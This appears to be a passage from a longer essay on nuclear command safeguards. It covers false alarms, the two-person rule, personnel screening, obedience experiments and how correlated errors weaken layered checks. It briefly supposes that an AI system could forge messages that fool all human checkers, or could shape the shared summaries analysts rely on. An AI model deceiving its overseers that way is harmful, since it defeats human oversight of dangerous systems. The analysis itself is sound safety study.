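In 1971, an authorized operator sent the wrong message to nearly every radio and television station in the United States. According to Blakemore's article for History.com, the Emergency Broadcast System was supposed to let the president speak to the whole country within ten minutes. To activate it, the National Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, would send an order by teletype. The order had to include that day's code word, which stations kept in a sealed envelope. The center also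 sent a test message every Saturday.

On Saturday, February 20, 1971, at 9:33 a.m. Eastern time, the operator on duty picked up the wrong tape for a test of the Emergency Broadcast System. The encyclopedia entry *Emergency Broadcast System* says he had three tapes, one for the test and two for real emergencies. Stations received an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting immediately, with the code word "hatefulness". OneTubeRadio's *1971 EBS False Alarm* (2021) describes disc jockeys ripping open their envelopes and finding that the code word was correct. Prairie Public (2020) names Les Maupin of Minot, North Dakota, near a Minuteman base, as one of the startled broadcasters.

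The authentication had worked, since the message did come from the warning center. Some stations obeyed it, including WOWO in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Many others carried on as normal, partly because a test was due at that hour. WTIC in Hartford, Connecticut, checked and found that the alert was an error, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. The stations that kept playing music were right, but in a real attack they would have left their listeners without a warning.

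A cancellation also needed a code word, and the center sent several faulty ones before sending a valid one about 40 minutes after the original message. Until then, a station that followed the rules strictly would have accepted the false alert and rejected the attempts to cancel it. Officials later moved the emergency tapes away from the transmitter so that only the test tape was within easy reach. According to Ultimate Classic Rock, a music site, the center also made major changes to how it sent alerts and tests.

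### The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

The Hawaii alert of January 13, 2018, is a closer comparison with deception than the 1971 alert, which came from a slip of the hand. State officials at first said that an employee in Hawaii had pressed the wrong button, but the Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the employee had acted on a false belief.

A night-shift supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill during a shift change. The supervisor telephoned the staff, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recorded warning that included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer heard that sentence but missed the word "exercise," and concluded that missiles were on their way. At 8:07 a.m. the officer selected the live alert and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. Phones across the state then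 showed a message telling people to take shelter from a ballistic missile.

Officials soon established that there was no missile, but the agency had not prepared a message for withdrawing a false alert. The correction did not reach people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency then began requiring two people to send an alert and wrote a cancellation message for any future false alarm.

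The officer in Hawaii was entitled to send an alert, used a valid account and meant to send it. An "are you sure?" prompt helps catch the kind of slip that happened in 1971, because it gives people a moment to notice what they have picked up. It does very little against a sincere mistake like the one in Hawaii, where the officer was sure. A colleague's opinion would probably have helped, since others on duty had understood that it was a drill, but not if they had all misheard the recording.

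No one intended to cause a public alert that morning, so the case is little evidence of how well a determined deceiver would do. It does show that a single convincing message can move a trained person from disbelief to action within about two minutes, even when the message contains the word "exercise".

### What a launch crew can know

Missile crews receive far more training than the staff of a state warning office, but they too must act on a match. In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles was lawful and had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. Hering argued that he needed to know, and the Air Force answered that a launch officer did not. In 1975 a board of officers recommended his discharge for failing to show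 acceptable qualities of leadership. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum made the case widely known in *Harper's* in 1978.

Hering had found a real gap. He was asking about a president's sanity, but the question applies equally to a sane president who has been lied to. A crew underground has hardly any way to answer it. The Air Force could have sent the reasons for a strike along with the order, but those reasons would have come from the same briefings that had convinced the president, and they would probably have convinced the crew too. To judge the order properly, the crew would need its own sources of information and the time to use them.

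In one contested story, a crew did question an authenticated order. Aaron Tovish told it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, relying mainly on the memories of John Bordne, a former airman. According to Bordne, on October 28, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American crews on Okinawa received an order to launch their nuclear cruise missiles, and the codes in it matched. The senior officer at his site, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the military was not at its highest state of alert, as he would have expected, and some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett asked headquarters to check and received an order to stand down. Bordne said Bassett also sent armed men to stop a lieutenant at another site who was ready to launch.

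There are good reasons to doubt this account. Bassett had died before the story appeared, and Bordne was recalling events more than fifty years old. Later in 2015, *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper that covers the American military, interviewed other veterans of the missile unit, who said the incident had not happened and parts of the account did not fit the procedures they remembered. No known official record confirms it. So it is not safe to count Okinawa as a known near miss or to cite it as evidence that crews will catch a false order.

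The reasoning in the story is useful even if Bassett never went through it. He is said to have noticed that a message with the right codes made no sense in the circumstances. WTIC's staff did something similar in 1971 when they checked an alert that had the right code word. But this kind of check depends on a mismatch between the order and what else people know. A deceiver who had first convinced the leadership that war was imminent would have removed much of that mismatch, because the alert level would have risen and the targets would have looked sensible.

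### Who holds the codes

Coded locks depend on the people who hold the codes or can order their release, and those people can be misled. Assertive control reduces the number of such people, which gives a deceiver fewer targets but means that a mistake by any one of them does more damage.

Even without believing that an attack has begun, a leader in a worsening crisis might agree to send codes to commanders in the field as a precaution, as Wiesner's memo allowed in 1962. Locks help least after such a decision. An article in War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized anything, and argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike.

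## The two-person rule and the screening of personnel

Coded locks still require a great deal of trust in the people who hold the codes and handle the weapons. The United States therefore requires that nobody work alone with a nuclear weapon and that everyone who works with one pass a screening program. These checks make it much harder for one disloyal, unstable or careless person to misuse a weapon. They offer less protection against a false message that convinces everyone who receives it, especially when the people checking each other tend to make the same mistakes.

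### What the two-person rule prevents

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction that the service has since replaced, described the two-person rule as a way to keep anyone acting alone from doing something wrong or unauthorized to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. Both members of a team needed training and a reliability certification, and each had to step in at once if the other did something wrong. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team, presumably because two newcomers might miss the same things.

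In missile launch centers, the equipment also enforces the two-person rule. *Two-man rule*, a short online primer from The President and the Bomb, describes two launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both within the time allowed.

The Air Force instruction defined a violation as a case in which a lone person in a restricted area had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon. By that definition, two officers who have both accepted the same false message are following the rule. Each sees the other acting correctly for the situation they both think they are in, so to object, one of them would have to find fault with the message.

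The rule still gives some protection against persuasion. An outsider who manipulated one crew member through flattery, blackmail or a false friendship would gain little unless the partner cooperated too. The partner might also notice a change in the crew member's behavior and report it. The protection is weakest when the same false information reaches both people through a channel they both trust.

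### What screening looks for

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual for the screening program, describes the program's purpose as protecting the nuclear deterrent from "insider threats". Commanders are responsible for the fitness of their personnel. Everyone in the program must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. An official can suspend someone from nuclear duties, for instance during medical treatment, without starting to revoke their certification.

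*Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (ClearanceJobs, 2025) lists screening criteria that include alertness, technical skill, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Sound judgment might help someone see through a deception, though interviews measure it poorly. Allegiance and a positive attitude could make someone easier to deceive, because people who believe in an organization may be more willing to trust a message that seems to come from it. This is a guess, and no known public study has tested it on nuclear personnel.

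Screening can miss even the people it is meant to catch. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from many guarded institutions. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted, longtime employee.

Most insiders give some warning. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or coworker, but their organizations had ignored the signs. A deceived officer might give no sign, because such a person could be loyal, healthy and free of debt, and would be dangerous only while the false belief lasted.

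The official definition of an insider does not easily cover this person. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines an insider as an "adversary" with authorized access, and an adversary as someone who commits or attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan criticize this emphasis on malice and warn that screening for loyalty will not catch people with poor judgment. They also quote Roger Johnston, a specialist in testing security systems, who considers careless and complacent employees a greater threat than malicious ones, partly because they often unintentionally help hostile outsiders.

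### How much a second person adds

In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, although its vault would open only if two managers worked together. The thieves, dressed as police officers, came to the managers' homes, seized their families and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. Requiring two managers could have stopped one corrupt manager, but the same threat worked on both.

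The value of a second person depends on how often both fail together. Suppose a false message fools each of two officers with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, it fools both with probability *p*². When *p* is 5%, that is 0.25%, so the second officer cuts the risk by a factor of twenty.

Errors are often not independent. Statisticians measure how closely two errors go together with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when one officer's error says nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always err together. The probability that the message fools both officers is then:

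*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the risk with independent errors. The second is the extra risk from whatever the two officers have in common. The table shows the results for *p* = 5%.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both are fooled | Chance that the second is fooled if the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | about 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | about 2.6% | 52.5% |
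| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A joint failure is about ten times as likely at a correlation of 0.5 as at 0, even though neither officer is easier to fool. At 0.5, the second officer only halves the risk. Training that halved *p* would cut the joint risk to a quarter if errors were independent, but only to about half at a correlation of 0.5.

Testing officers one at a time would not reveal the correlation. Suppose 4% of a forger's messages are good enough to fool anyone, and each officer independently falls for 1% of the rest. Each officer, tested alone, would reject about 95% of the forgeries, much as in the example above. But a pair would accept about 4% of them, and so would a group of ten. The correlation in this case is about 0.8. A more skilled forger, whether a person or an AI system, would do harm mainly by producing more of the messages that fool anyone, and adding officers would not help to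 stop those messages.

### Why people make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause of correlated errors is a shared source. Two officers who read the same screen or hear the same briefing will tend to be wrong at the same time, but people with the same source don't always make the same mistake. During Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, others on duty heard the same recording as the officer who sent the warning and understood that it was a drill.

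People also copy one another. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length after hearing six to eight actors give the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* reports that Asch's 123 participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of those trials, and that the average across 44 close replications was 25%. The task was easy and the actors had no authority. A single partner would probably have less influence than a group of actors, but a partner of higher rank might have more.

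Routine affects whole groups in a similar way. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms. But a new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and Bunn and Sagan write that the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and took it for construction work. Having more guards on duty did not help, because they had all learned from the same false alarms that alarms meant nothing.

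### The hospital experiments

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues ran the best-known field experiment on obedience to rank. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a daily maximum of 10 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

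The order broke the hospital's rules because nurses were not allowed to take drug orders by telephone, the ward had not approved the drug, and the dose was too high. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set about giving it before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was a harmless sugar pill. Only one nurse questioned who the caller was and why he was on the ward.

About half of the 21 said afterwards that they had not noticed the excessive dose. The others had noticed it and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. These failures call for different remedies. A second nurse reading the label aloud might have caught the oversight, but one who also trusted doctors would not have corrected the assumption.

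Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough, because most of this group were students and none was under pressure. Still, it is a reason to be careful with assurances from any profession, including the military, that its members would question a suspicious order.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a different version in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses were also free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the drug. Because the study changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues together, we can't tell which change made the difference. A known doctor's name would, if anything, seem to make the order more convincing, so the nurses' knowledge of the drug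 and their access to colleagues are more likely explanations.

Having colleagues in the room does not always stop people from following a wrong order. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, studied 48 hospital teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerous heart rhythm. An actor playing a senior doctor came in partway through and gave an incorrect order. Half of the teams followed it, according to Simply Psychology. Teams were more likely to comply when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor was more domineering. These were trained professionals working together on a familiar task, so they resemble a military crew more closely than a lone nurse on a night shift does.

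### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962 are more famous, but most accounts describe only one version. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the person receiving them was an actor. Milgram counted how many volunteers went up to 450 volts.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of them in *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and found that 323 of 740 volunteers (43.6%) continued to the maximum shock. The rate varied enormously between versions.

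| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers (actors) urge obedience | 29 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
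| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |

The most encouraging finding for the two-person rule is that obedience fell from 62.5% to 10% when two companions openly refused to continue. A partner who refuses gives the other person a reason, and perhaps the courage, to refuse too. Disagreement between the two experimenters had a similar effect, which suggests that an open dispute among senior officers would make their subordinates more cautious.

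The last row of the table is less comforting, because almost everyone carried on when another person pressed the switch. Nuclear procedures also divide the work between people. This prevents a lone actor from succeeding, but it may leave each person feeling less responsible for the result.

Milgram's and Hofling's results seem to conflict on whether distance weakens obedience. Obedience dropped when Milgram's experimenter left the room, yet nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a doctor who was only a voice on the telephone. Custom may explain the difference. The nurses told interviewers that doctors often gave orders by telephone, against the rules, and became annoyed when a nurse refused. Milgram's volunteers were not used to taking orders from an absent scientist. Missile crews are more like the nurses in this respect, because their orders always come from far away.

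Milgram's figures are less reliable than they look. Each version of the experiment had only 20 or 40 participants. Haslam and colleagues note that many volunteers seem to have doubted that the setup was real, and that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond the script. The large differences between versions, such as the effect of companions who refuse, are more reliable than any exact percentage.

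### How far the experiments apply to trained crews

Missile and bomber crews drill constantly, know their procedures far better than Milgram's volunteers knew theirs, and know that outsiders may try to trick them. These are good reasons to expect fewer crude errors, and Hofling's 21 out of 22 is not an estimate of how many launch officers would obey a stranger on the telephone.

Another difference is that the nurses broke the rules by obeying, whereas a crew that carries out a properly authenticated order is following them. Experiments on improper obedience therefore provide little evidence of what a crew would do with a genuine order obtained by deception.

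The experiments are more relevant to when a second person helps. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew how much Valium was too much, so they could judge the order for themselves. A colleague without that knowledge would have helped much less. Two officers in an underground launch center are more like Hofling's nurses in this respect because, as the Hering case showed, they have hardly any way to check the reasons for a strike.

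### Minot, Malmstrom and Bybit

The clearest failure of layered checks on American nuclear weapons involved no deception. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads.

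Air Force investigators found that crews had skipped or rushed their checks when they took the missiles out of storage, when they moved them to the aircraft and when they loaded them. A member of the flight crew inspected the missiles under only one wing, where all six carried dummy warheads. The bomber stood on the runway apron overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next day. Airmen at Barksdale noticed the warheads that evening, after about a day and a half in which nobody in the Air Force had known they were missing.

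If four groups each independently missed such an error one time in twenty, all four would miss it once in 160,000 times. The real chance was clearly much higher, because the groups shared habits and a mistaken belief about what was on the aircraft. Each could also assume that the previous group had looked. The Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009 to take charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles, after what Inside Defense calls two notable nuclear-related mishaps, one of which was the flight from Minot.

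In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators looking into illegal drugs had found text messages containing the answers. The Air Force took more than 90 officers off launch duty, about half of those at the base, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. It later removed nine commanders from their posts. The passing mark was 90%, but many officers believed their careers depended on perfect scores.

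The officers involved in the cheating had all passed the reliability screening, which obliged them to report one another. Dozens of people who should have been independent sources of warning stayed silent for the same reasons, friendship and a shared view that the tests were unfair. Their commanders saw excellent scores. Nobody has suggested that the cheating brought any weapon close to misuse, and the officers may well have known their jobs. The guards at Y-12 had also cheated about ten years earlier. Their managers told them in advance which buildings a mock attack would target, and until 2003 the guard force collected ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses.

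Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 in a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. Several people had to approve any large transfer from the account. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed transfers to the approvers, so all of them saw what looked like a routine payment. The approvers were honest and their approvals were valid. In the formula, *r* was close to 1, and the exchange had little more protection than a single approver would have given it.

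People tend to judge a procedure's safety by counting signatures, but at Bybit the number of signatures hardly mattered because the signers all relied on one source of information. The comparison with a nuclear command system is limited, since no one had to persuade Bybit's approvers of anything and a commercial exchange is a much easier target.

### Whether more people make a system safer

The political scientist Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards, approvals and inspections, the usual response to a security failure, can backfire for three reasons. An added person may introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers. People may also shirk because they assume that someone else is paying attention. An organization may overcompensate by taking more risks because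 it feels better protected.

Even diligent people can shirk a check if each assumes that someone else is doing it. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, investigators had seen emails between him and a suspected terrorist. Bunn and Sagan describe how offices in San Diego and Washington each believed that the other was monitoring his messages, when neither was. Together, the two offices scrutinized him less than one office with sole responsibility might have.

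According to Bruce Blair, Strategic Air Command let one of two launch officers sleep once an outside code protected the missiles. This trade resembles overcompensation. The code added protection, but letting an officer sleep weakened the two-person check, so the overall improvement was smaller than the code alone would have made.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would cut the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The two assumptions give very different results.

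| Number of guards | Effectiveness of the whole force, Sagan's assumption | Effectiveness of the whole force, Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The second guard is worth having under both Bunn's and Sagan's assumptions. Further guards may help under Bunn's assumption and do harm under Sagan's. So the argument about redundancy is no reason to give up the two-person rule, but it is a reason to doubt that a long list of approvals is safer than a short one. Bunn also points out that a larger staff can make a two-person rule possible where it was not before, and that the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule.

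Both columns make the optimistic assumption that the guards' remaining errors are independent. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation. Adding guards could make the simulated system less secure because of common-mode errors, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they are consistent with the correlation formula in showing that shared errors are the main problem.

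### The limited room for conversation

There is a good argument against applying the hospital experiments to nuclear launch. Hofling's caller succeeded by giving a name, a reason and a promise to sign later, and the nurses had no secret information to test him against. A launch crew receives a short coded message, compares it with material it already holds, and rejects it if the two don't match. Persuasive skill would not help an AI system pass that check.

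Correlation between the two officers' decisions helps the crew in this case. Both officers apply the same test, which is a good one and depends very little on judgment, so they will nearly always agree in rejecting a forgery that lacks the secret.

Because a valid code proves only who sent an order, the same narrow procedure gives no protection against an order from a president who has been misled. Each officer is almost certain to accept such an order, so requiring a second officer barely lowers the chance that both will accept it.

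Most work in nuclear command also involves far more conversation than a launch does. Analysts discuss warning data, advisers brief leaders, and maintenance crews plan their days by schedule and telephone. Two analysts who rely on the same AI-written summary may agree only because they read the same text, and a tendency to trust machines would make their errors more alike. The airmen at Minot were doing this more ordinary work. They had no secret code for checking which missiles were safe to load, so they relied on a schedule and on each other.

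## False attack warnings and how people caught them

Unlike the airmen at Minot, officers who watch for missile attacks can compare a warning on their screens with reports from separate sensors. This comparison exposed two of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. In other cases the sensors had detected something real, or could not quickly confirm or rule out an attack, and people had to judge whether an attack was plausible.

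### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. Screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed the same thing. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter explaining how officers had recognized the error.

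Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not fit their other information. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up nothing. The infrared satellites were also working and showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack.

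The alarm still sent up ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews did go on higher alert and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote his report within two weeks of the event, but it also included talking points for reassuring Congress and the allies.

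Newspapers blamed the alarm on someone who had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Staff were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and it somehow reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the Air Force set up a separate $16 million test center after the alarm.

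The false attack looked convincing because people had designed it to look like an attack, and NORAD's staff could not tell from the display alone that it was false. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm that month, which made officers skeptical from the start. They might have doubted the same display less after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within weeks, when an attack would have seemed more likely.

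### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even when the data were doubtful. SAC's staff also telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed no missiles.

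Hart and Goldwater told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that officers had reason to doubt the warning because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each command post was receiving a different picture. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the Pentagon's display at one point showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The officers suspected an error from the beginning but took 32 minutes to end the emergency conference.

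The cause was a worn-out 46-cent circuit. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. It had done so for six seconds on May 28 and did so again on June 6, despite a new program that engineers had installed to catch the error.

Part of the response to the alarm went ahead after officers had stopped believing it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But this also set off preparations to launch an airborne command post in the Pacific, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

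NORAD then changed its test message and installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. Brown also wrote to Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one "to be ignored".

In a well-known story from his memoirs, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive linked the story to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June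 3, 1980. Because the date is disputed, the details are too uncertain to show how close either false alarm came to reaching the president.

### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites

On September 26, 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite warning center near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real American attack would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the country, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it would have detected real missiles only some minutes after their launch, so it could not help him at first.

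The Soviet military put the warning system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Petrov knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs. Even so, he could not relax until about 23 minutes had passed and no missiles had landed.

The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the designers had tried to prevent this by having the satellites view the American missile fields from a very shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space rather than bright clouds. The remaining risk of false alarms may be one reason the Soviet Union added a second group of satellites in a different orbit. Reflected sunlight is much less likely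 to mislead satellites in two positions at once.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) disputes the common claim that he did, because the Soviet Union had organized its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. If that is right, a false report from Petrov would probably not have caused a launch by itself. His reasons for doubt were still good, though one depended on luck, because the error happened to show only five missiles, whereas the simulated attack of 1979 had shown hundreds.

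### General Perroots and Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its forces rehearsed a nuclear attack and loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. The United States was about to send missiles to Europe that could reach Moscow very quickly, and Soviet leaders worried that the exercise was cover for a real strike. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the Soviets prepared weapons with real warheads. American intelligence noticed, but Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised against responding in kind.

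The difficulty was working out what real preparations meant, since no equipment had failed and there was no false signal to find. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Perroots's later account of a halt in Soviet flights: "The absence of flying could always be explained". Photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany caused alarm only on November 9, a week into the halt.

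Perroots may have understood that the Soviet forces were frightened, or he may have known too little to be frightened himself. Restraint would have been the right choice either way, but it would be evidence of good judgment only if he understood their fear. American officials took years to agree that there had been any danger. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not expected war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisory board, which found that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

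### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket that NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues show why the radar computers almost certainly raised an alarm. The rocket's speed and altitude matched those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. One of its discarded stages trailed behind it as a Trident's would, and it shed its nose cone at about the right height.

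The rocket was alone and flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from American silos would take to Moscow. It could therefore have been an attempt to blind Russia's radars with high-altitude explosions before a larger attack. Russia's satellites showed no launches from the American silos, and blinding the radars would have made little sense without such launches.

The satellites could not watch the oceans, however, so Russian leaders could not rule out an attack by submarines. They reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert, and President Boris Yeltsin took part in the assessment. In a real attack, missiles from a submarine in the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars detected them.

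The incident did not lead to better warning equipment in the following years. Forden and colleagues cite an American estimate that by 2000 Russia's satellites could provide warning for at most 17 hours a day. In March 2025 the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported that Russia seemed to have only three warning satellites.

### What two kinds of sensor can establish

Dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking satellites against radar, works well against natural errors because something that misleads one sensor usually doesn't mislead the other. Bright sunlight on clouds can mislead an infrared satellite, but the clouds don't return a missile's radar echo. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack, but the moon doesn't look like a rocket flame to an infrared satellite.

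The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in computers that handled data from the sensors. Officers could detect the errors because some sensors also sent their data to each command post without going through NORAD. If every screen had depended on NORAD's computers, even two excellent sensors would not have helped officers detect the errors.

Another kind of sensor is less useful when the mistake concerns the meaning of something real.

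| Alarm | What people or machines got wrong | What other sensors could show |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data appeared as a live attack | There were no missiles |
| June 1980 | A circuit wrote false numbers into messages | There were no missiles |
| September 1983 | Sunlight appeared as missile exhaust | There were no missiles, but only after some minutes |
| November 1983 | Each side might take the other's preparations for an attack | The preparations were real |
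| January 1995 | A research rocket resembled a submarine missile | There were no launches from American silos |

If a satellite and a radar both correctly detect a rocket, an adviser could still persuade the president, wrongly, that it is the start of an attack. Checking the sensors again would only confirm the rocket, and their agreement might even make the false explanation more convincing. To challenge it, the president would need other information, such as notice of a scientific launch or a conversation with the other government.

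Software that combines all the sensor data into one assessment could weaken even the protection against faults. An officer who sees only that assessment can't compare it with the original data, as SAC's officers did with the processed warning in 1980.

### Why the known cases do not give a success rate

People caught all five of these false alarms, but five successes would be weak evidence that people nearly always catch them, even if the five were a fair sample. If each alarm had had a 45% chance of ending in disaster, all five would still have ended safely about one time in 20.

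The known false alarms are a biased sample. One that led to a full nuclear war might leave nobody to study it, so historians would find a record of successes whether people were very reliable or merely lucky, a problem called survivorship bias. Secrecy also distorts the record. The public did not learn of the alarm of May 28, 1980, until decades later, and far less is known about Soviet and Chinese alarms than about American ones.

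The famous cases may also give too bleak an impression, because they leave out routine successes. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in that period led to the next level of conference, and none led to the highest level, which includes the president. The senators concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, since starting the bombers' engines was still many steps short of using their weapons.

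Critics reply that the same errors could have been far more dangerous in different circumstances. Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have reacted more strongly to a false alarm that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was possible, because in March 1980, four months after the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens, a Soviet exercise included the launch of four submarine missiles, one of which briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. GAO later found that NORAD's repairs had not ended false reports.

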